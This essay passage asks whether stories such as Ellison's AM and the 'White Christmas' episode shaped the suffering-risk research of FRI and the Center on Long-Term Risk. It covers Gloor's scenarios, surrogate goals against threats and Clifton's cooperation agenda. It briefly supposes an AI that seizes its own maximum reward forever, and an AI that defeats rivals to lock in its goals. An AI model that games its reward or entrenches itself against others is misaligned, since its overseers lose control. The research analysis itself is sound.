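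The argument differs from Pascal's as long as the probability is not tiny. Suppose an s-risk would be a million times as bad as extinction. If its probability is 1 per cent, it is an ordinary danger that anyone should take seriously. If its probability is one in ten million, the expected harm still equals that of a 10 per cent chance of extinction, but nobody could tell that probability apart from one a thousand times smaller. The argument then works just like Pascal's, because its conclusion depends entirely on the size of the stakes.

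Some readers suspected that vivid stories did mislead people. On LessWrong, cousin_it wrote that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than an existential risk without being a million times less probable, and so deserved priority. Another member replied that this sounded like "a recipe for Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger gets your money by threatening something so terrible that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. cousin_it answered that this was true only if one-in-a-million events were as rare as meeting God in person.

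That is a fair reply, but a third member also disputed the million. Suppose you think two moral views are equally plausible. On one, an s-risk is a million times as bad as extinction, and on the other they are equally bad. If you count extinction as one unit of badness on both views, s-risks are on average about 500,000 times as bad. If you instead count the s-risk as one unit, extinction is on average about half as bad, so s-risks are only twice as bad. Only the unit has changed, so a huge ratio may come from how the calculation was set up.

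Greta's story does little harm to this warning, since her ordeal looks like an abuse of labour and not like a punishment in hell.

### The worst risk and the first priority

Both versions include the second warning. Daniel presented an argument he called flawed, and said he wasn't claiming that anyone had made it. The argument is that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, s-risks are the worst risks, and so the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks.

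Daniel accepted the second premise because he had defined s-risks as having the largest scope and severity. He rejected the first because whether to work on a risk depends on how bad it is, how probable it is, how easily people can reduce it, and how many are already working on it. Working on s-risks would make no sense if they had no chance of happening or if nobody could do anything about them. He set aside one reading of the first premise, on which preventing the worst outcomes matters more as a matter of values.

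At least one reader still came away with the flawed argument. This LessWrong member suspected "some sort of argument by definition", in which Daniel defined s-risks as the worst things possible and then concluded that effective altruists should work on them. The talk's title, which describes s-risks as the worst existential risks, surely contributed to this reading.

Daniel argued that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI, since only a few extra assumptions separate the two. But a few assumptions can make an outcome much less likely. If there is an 80 per cent chance that programs can suffer, a 50 per cent chance that a paperclip maximiser then creates such programs, and a 50 per cent chance that their suffering reaches a cosmic scale, the s-risk is a fifth as likely as the paperclip maximiser itself, which fits Daniel's description. With chances of 50, 20 and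 10 per cent, it is a hundredth as likely, and those figures aren't obviously less reasonable.

The LessWrong member who disputed the million also guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less probable than extinction and the available ways of reducing them perhaps 10 times less effective. On those figures, s-risks would have to be more than 1,000 times as bad as extinction to take priority. Someone with strongly suffering-focused views might well think they are, but many others would not, and they might disagree with Daniel only about the probabilities.

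The opening story does work against this second warning. It conveys severity very well because months alone in a white room are easy to imagine. It can't convey how likely such futures are, how much anyone can do about them, or how few people are trying. Daniel said the flawed argument leaves out these considerations, and he had to explain them in plain prose after the audience had heard Greta's story.

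## Did the stories steer the research that followed?

Stories can influence what people choose to study as well as what they think is likely. By the end of 2017, FRI's researchers had used Greta to open a talk and had cited Ellison in a journal. There are three ways in which such stories might have affected the group's later work, and each would leave different traces:

- The stories set the agenda. In that case, research questions would appear after the group took up the stories, and researchers would concentrate on torturers and on victims who resemble people.
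- The stories illustrated an agenda that already existed. The main scenarios would then be older than the stories, and a reader could delete the fiction from a paper without damaging its argument.
- Researchers defined their work against the stories. They would then bring up torturing machines in order to reject them, or choose topics for being unlike them.

The answer could also differ from one topic to another.

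### FRI's scenarios before the Boston talk

About a year before Daniel's talk, Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, asked which futures people should try hardest to avoid if they fail to control a powerful AI. He listed ways things could go wrong, grouped them, and matched each group with possible remedies. The report is dated June 2016 but links to a blog post of 8 July, so someone was still editing it a little later.

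Gloor's main reason was that avoiding the worst outcomes looked easier than reaching the best one. A utopia would require the right people to build the AI, work out how to give it values, describe those values well, and get some difficult decision theory right. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance of all four succeeding would be about 24 per cent. Avoiding the worst futures might not require all four. He also thought that people with almost any values could support the work, and that hardly anyone was doing it.

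He said FRI hadn't concentrated on this earlier because it had been too focused on whether AI safety as a whole is good for people who want to reduce suffering. He now thought that question might matter less, because such a broad field was bound to contain some useful projects.

His nine scenarios fall into three groups:

- Controlled AI with bad goals. The makers get exactly the AI they wanted, but it ignores animals and strange minds, or punishes a hated group, or pursues happiness with no concern for the suffering it causes on the way. Or it gives every living person a planet or galaxy to rule as they like.
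- Near misses. The makers mean well and make a mistake. For example, the AI fills the universe with creatures in conditions that are supposed to be good for them but make them miserable. Or it cares about minds in the right way but has faulty assumptions that make it act unpredictably.
- Uncontrolled AI. The AI has goals nobody intended, and it causes suffering through its worker programs, its simulations of evolution, or wars with other AIs.

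Only two of the nine depend on somebody wanting others to suffer. One is the AI built to punish, and Gloor's example was religious fundamentalists punishing sinners. The other is the private galaxies, whose rulers might include psychopaths or people who find others' pain amusing.

Most of the remaining scenarios are older than Greta. Gloor credited Tomasik with the central idea and linked to the discussion of suffering subroutines in Tomasik's essay on future suffering. He also cited Tomasik's paper on whether simple learning programs matter morally, published in October 2014, two months before "White Christmas". The simulations came from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014. So FRI can't have taken these ideas from Greta, but the dates don't rule out Ellison's 1967 story as a source.

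The content of the research is better evidence about AM's influence. Gloor suggested that the worst uncontrolled AIs might be ones with very modest goals. Each computer that a paperclip maximiser runs for some other purpose leaves it with fewer paperclips. A "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe, would fill a galaxy with defences, research and simulations, any of which might contain minds that suffer. If a maximiser used 1 per cent of its resources for such things and a protector with equal resources used 99 per cent, the protector would run 99 times as much of the computation that might involve suffering.

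Gloor therefore thought that safety work on AI that learns from rewards might be especially valuable. Such an AI may find a way to give itself the maximum reward forever, and from then on it would behave much like a paperclip protector. DeepMind's recent successes with this kind of AI also made it seem a likely route to superintelligence. Gloor would probably not have singled out a machine devoted to one paperclip if AM had been his model of a bad outcome.

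Gloor named no story, but next to his mention of private galaxies he linked to a Reddit forum called simstorture and to a post on the entertainment site Moviepilot. The forum's name suggests players who torment their characters in *The Sims*, a game about running simulated households. If so, it is evidence of something people actually do, unlike a fictional plot. It is still weak evidence about how the players would treat minds that can feel, since they know the characters can't.

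### Human cruelty in the 2017 paper

Sotala and Gloor reprinted much of this material in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, where they asked whether s-risks deserve about as much work as extinction. They argued that a risk deserves work if it is severe, reasonably probable and possible to reduce, and they surveyed ethics, history and psychology to show that s-risks meet all three conditions. They distinguished three kinds of bad outcome:

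| Outcome | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | At some time, part of the population suffers so much that the total overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history | One in a thousand of 10^20 people lives in hellish conditions |
| Net suffering | At some time, more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones | Six in ten people are mostly unhappy, but conditions improve later |
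| Pan-generational net suffering | The unhappy outnumber the happy among all the people who will ever live | Conditions never improve |

In the first example, 10^17 people are suffering, about a million times as many as have ever lived. But 99.9% of the population is not suffering, so many moral views would still prefer that future to extinction.

AM's cave fits this scheme awkwardly. The only five people left are all in torment, so it counts as net suffering, but it is far too small to be an s-risk. The categories follow differences between moral theories, such as whether a period of misery is acceptable if enough happy people live afterwards, and evidently weren't designed with AM in mind.

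The most vivid passage in Sotala and Gloor's paper comes from Bostrom, not from a story. He had suggested that anxious or unhappy minds might be the most productive workers, and he asked readers to imagine running on a steep treadmill when their next break, more than 49 years away, is death. "You wish you had not been born," he wrote. Sotala and Gloor used this to show how competition could produce misery that nobody wants, just as countries maintain armies that all of them would like to halve. They also cited Robin Hanson's more optimistic view that emulated workers would generally be happy, but noted that it depends on well-being happening to be profitable.

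Another of their arguments was the Anna Karenina principle, named after the first line of Tolstoy's novel. It holds that success requires many things to go right, so a single fault is enough for failure. The evidence they cited was about domesticating animals and the microbes that live in them.

The section on deliberate cruelty, where most of the stories appear, relies on real evidence that does not depend on the fiction. Besides gladiators and Aum Shinrikyo, Sotala and Gloor described Eric Harris, one of the Columbine High School killers, who wrote at length about wanting to torture people.

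The stories may have supplied some of the scenarios. The criminals whom a society tortures forever resemble Ted and Joe's copy, and the slaves whose owners heal them after each injury resemble the robots in *Westworld*. Gloor's 2016 list includes an AI that punishes sinners but not the healed slaves, and *Westworld* began in October 2016, between the list and the paper. This is the best sign in either text that a story added something, though the idea is simple enough that someone could have thought of it without the series.

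If it did add something, it didn't affect their recommendations, none of which is about prisons or theme parks. They called for work on making AI share human values, on the biology and algorithms of suffering, and on the economics and game theory of extortion. They also repeated Gloor's proposal for a fallback goal, a simpler and less ambitious aim that an AI would adopt if its main goal failed certain safety tests. They warned that the fallback shouldn't be to reduce suffering, because other AIs could then create suffering to blackmail it.

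One recommendation does concern something like AM. If an AI contains a full description of human values, V, and tries to maximise it, a small error could make it maximise −V, which might produce enormous suffering. Such an AI would be at least as dangerous as AM, but it wouldn't need to resent anyone. Sotala and Gloor took up Yudkowsky's suggestion that designers should never give an AI a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goal wouldn't make it pursue anything worse than death. This remedy follows from how the goal is stored, and it would make as much sense to someone who had never read Ellison.

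### From scenarios to causes

A few months later, Baumann (2018) asked in *A typology of s-risks* how s-risks could come about. He kept the incidental and agential kinds from his earlier introduction and added natural s-risks, in which astronomical suffering occurs without any powerful agent being involved. Wild animals suffering on many planets would be a natural s-risk, unless humans had taken them there, which would make it an incidental one. He found natural s-risks less worrying than the others because we see no signs of life elsewhere.

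He also divided incidental s-risks by motive. Suffering may be a by-product of efficient production, as on factory farms. It may be useful for gaining information, as in animal experiments or simulations an AI runs to predict what others will do. Or it may be part of someone's entertainment, and here Baumann mentioned the violence in video games and films, which he called victimless as long as it is fictional. As Gloor did when he linked to the forum, Baumann used fiction only as evidence of what people enjoy, alongside gladiator fights and public executions.

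Baumann explained that he outlined many scenarios rather than describing any in detail because he thought s-risks probably have a broad range of sources and, like Daniel, he was wary of people's tendency to judge by what comes easily to mind. He added that his examples together might account for only a small fraction of s-risks, because we may be as badly placed to foresee the others as medieval scholars were to foresee the atomic bomb.

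Baumann's warning is the closest any of these researchers came to setting their work apart from stories. But he was objecting to detail in general, and his objection would also apply to a long account of factory farming. He updated the text in 2022, and it now refers to his 2020 work with Althaus on malevolence, so he may have added the warning after 2018.

He went further in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2019 post *Risk factors for s-risks*. He wrote that considering individual scenarios "tends to be highly speculative", so he looked at conditions that would make s-risks more likely or more severe. He compared this to disaster prevention, where bad government doesn't cause an earthquake but makes the damage worse. A story can't help much with that kind of question because it has to be about one particular disaster.

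### Threats

FRI's most technical work in these years was about threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the central idea in unpublished work at FRI in 2016, and Baumann published it in a blog post in 2017. This work also began before the Boston talk. Yudkowsky had a similar idea independently.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann asked how to prevent the worst results when someone carries out a threat. In his example, Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. To protect herself, Alice changes what she cares about so that she also dreads the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If this works, Bob threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, the only result is a harmless sphere.

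The details are difficult, and Baumann spent most of the post on them:

- The new goal mustn't get in Alice's way when nobody is threatening her. This is why he chose something that almost never occurs.
- Bob mustn't be able to threaten both goals at once. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would cover both.
- Bob has to believe that Alice has really changed. Otherwise he will go back to threatening her life.
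- Threats against the sphere should be about as attractive to Bob as threats against her life. If they are more attractive, he will make more of them, and if they are less attractive, he may punish her for changing.

Baumann doubted that humans could change their goals like this, though he suggested in a note that strong reactions to flag burning might work similarly. He thought the method was more realistic for AI systems, because programmers could build in the surrogate goal from the start. Yudkowsky had objected that Alice would have reason to repeat the trick, replacing the sphere she now dreads with something else. Baumann answered that she could also come to care about keeping her new values, but admitted that it wasn't clear how to arrange this.

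The idea then became part of a larger programme. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, asked how to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, or between people who use them. He drew on game theory, economics, machine learning and international relations. He thought the question mattered because the losses from failed bargaining may grow enormously as the parties become more capable, and because AI may change how well they can make binding commitments and predict one another.

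He represented a threat with a simple game. In each cell, the first number is the result for the target and the second is the result for the threatener:

| | Threaten | Don't threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Refuse | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

The threatener does best to stay quiet if the target is sure to refuse, and to make the threat if the target is sure to give in. If each side expects the other to back down, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. If the target refuses one threat in ten, it loses 5.5 on average per threat. With a perfect surrogate goal, the target loses nothing it originally cared about when a threat is carried out, so its average loss falls to 4.5. The threatener gains 4.3 on average in both cases, so it has no reason to object.

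Clifton also discussed how countries could avoid some wars. Political scientists have argued that rational countries fight because they can't trust each other to keep an agreement, have private information about their strength, or can't divide the thing they want. Clifton showed a way around the last problem. Suppose two countries both want a territory worth 100, one would win a war with 60 per cent probability, and fighting would cause each of them losses worth 20. War is then worth 40 to the stronger country and 20 to the weaker one. If they trusted a computer simulation to decide the winner with the same odds, it would be worth 60 and 40, so both would do better than by fighting.

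He suggested nuclear deterrence, ransomware, kidnapping and extortion rackets as case studies. He also worried that the research could do harm, because a better understanding of commitments might make threats more effective, and because some people thought that naive use of formal models had done more harm than good in Cold War strategy.

The idea has since moved from theory to experiment. In April 2026, researchers reported trying to make a language-model agent react to threats to burn money as it would to ordinary threats. They compared four methods based on instructions in the prompt, further training, and extra steps built around the model. Further training and the extra steps produced the intended reactions more precisely than instructions alone. The extra steps did best overall when the researchers also considered side effects on the agent's other behaviour.

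Work on surrogate goals is hard to trace to any torment fiction. A surrogate goal would be useless against AM, which wants only its victims' pain and makes no demand they could accept or refuse. It would also be useless to Joe's copy, because the police already have his confession. Greta's case is a little closer because Matt does want something, but Baumann used Alice and Bob as his example instead.

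The missing citations matter less than the fact that the proposals don't fit the stories, because researchers may rarely admit to getting ideas from television. Suppose a researcher steered by a story would leave it out of a given text 60 per cent of the time, and any other researcher would name no story 90 per cent of the time. Gloor's 2016 report, Baumann's typology and his post on threats name no stories. If each text counts as separate evidence, a reader who started at 50 per cent would lower the chance that stories steered FRI's research to about 23 per cent. But if all three leave stories out because the group shared a sober way of writing, they count as only one piece of evidence, and the chance falls only to 40 per cent.

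### Malevolent people

Althaus and Baumann's 2020 work on malevolent actors fits much better. AM is a powerful being that enjoys the suffering of others, and Althaus and Baumann worried about what such a being might do with advanced technology. If a story set any part of the agenda, it was most likely this part.

The examples, however, came from history and psychology. In his typology, Baumann describes malevolence in terms of personality traits such as narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, and he names Hitler and Stalin as powerful people who caused great harm. He refers readers to his work with Althaus for the concept's scientific basis and for steps that might keep malevolent people from becoming leaders. Neither he nor DiGiovanni, who also cites that work, connects it with a story.

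The topic also had a history within FRI. Gloor had mentioned psychopaths and religious punishment in 2016. A year later, in their paper's section on cruelty, Sotala and Gloor cited Ellison, as well as work by Phil Torres on people who want to hurt others, even at the cost of their own lives. They thanked Althaus and Baumann for comments on the paper. Althaus and Baumann, who later wrote about malevolence, had therefore probably read the page that mentions both AM and a real murderer.

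This shows that they could have taken the idea from Ellison, but it is little evidence that they did. Anyone who went to school in Europe has heard of Hitler, which is reason enough to worry about sadists in power without having read Ellison's story. The remedies also suggest a different source. Steps to keep malevolent people out of power are designed for human institutions and would do nothing about a machine that developed its hatred after it was switched on. Someone who began from AM would more naturally have asked how an AI could come to hate.

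Another possibility is that the stories delayed this work. In 2017, Daniel thought evil intent was a tiny part of the problem, and he wanted to keep s-risks separate from traditional ideas of hell. If other people at FRI felt the same, they may have avoided the subject of cruelty because it sounded like bad science fiction. This is compatible with the four years that passed between Gloor's remark about psychopaths and the first work by FRI's circle devoted to malevolence. But FRI was a small group with many neglected questions, and four years isn't long to leave one of them unstudied. None of its researchers gave embarrassment as a reason.

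The later research treats cruelty as one cause among several. In his 2023 guide, DiGiovanni listed as targeted ways to reduce s-risks:

- research on AI designs that are less prone to destructive conflict or to near misses
- some work on decision theory
- coordination between AI laboratories, and better security within them
- models of the features of future civilisations that affect s-risks

Most of this continues the work of Gloor and Clifton. DiGiovanni concentrated on AI because it might lock the world into one state for a very long time. We can't usually predict the effects of our actions centuries ahead, but if the world might soon settle into one of several lasting states, we only need to predict which state our actions make more likely. The first AI to defeat its competitors and protect its own goals could determine which state that is. This argument would apply equally to an indifferent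 AI and a hateful one.

### Did Greta draw attention away from simpler minds?

Some critics might accept all this and still say the stories distorted the research. Greta is human in everything but her body, and audiences sympathise with her at once. Researchers who kept her in mind might spend too much time on copied humans and too little on animals or simple programs that can't speak. The questions after Daniel's talk show she had this effect on at least some of his listeners.

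The research offers some support for the charge. Gloor included a proposal for a world in which people develop brain emulation before other advanced AI. He thought the AI that followed would probably resemble a human brain, and so be more likely to have human-like values that go wrong. Bostrom's runner on the treadmill is also an emulated human. Most of Sotala and Gloor's scenarios of cruelty have human victims or characters who resemble humans.

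But simulations and suffering subroutines were in Tomasik's essay before the talk, and researchers kept writing about them afterwards. Gloor's first worry about a well-controlled AI was that it might not care about "weird" or voiceless minds. Baumann wrote that his examples mainly concerned animals and artificial minds because s-risks that affect humans are likely to be less neglected. He deliberately chose this focus to resist the bias that critics suspect.

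Sotala and Gloor also discussed simple minds more carefully than human ones. They asked why an AI might build workers that suffer but are seldom happy, and found a possible answer in psychology. On one theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. An AI that wanted obedient workers might have a use for fear but not for friendships. This argument doesn't require the workers to be like Greta, and Sotala and Gloor added that the simpler the programs that can suffer, the more of them an indifferent AI is likely to create.

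So the stories probably didn't draw research away from simple minds, but Clifton's agenda may have. It is about parties that can make threats, sign agreements and go to war. Hens and suffering subroutines can do none of these things, so they come into such a theory only as victims of other parties' disputes. The reasons for this change of focus came from economics and international relations, and there are good arguments for it, since a war between powerful AIs could be catastrophic for everyone. It may still leave less attention for the futures Gloor described, in which nobody is fighting and an AI doesn't care what its workers feel. Clifton noted that the Center on Long-Term Risk's research was broader than his agenda, so the organisation hadn't abandoned those futures.
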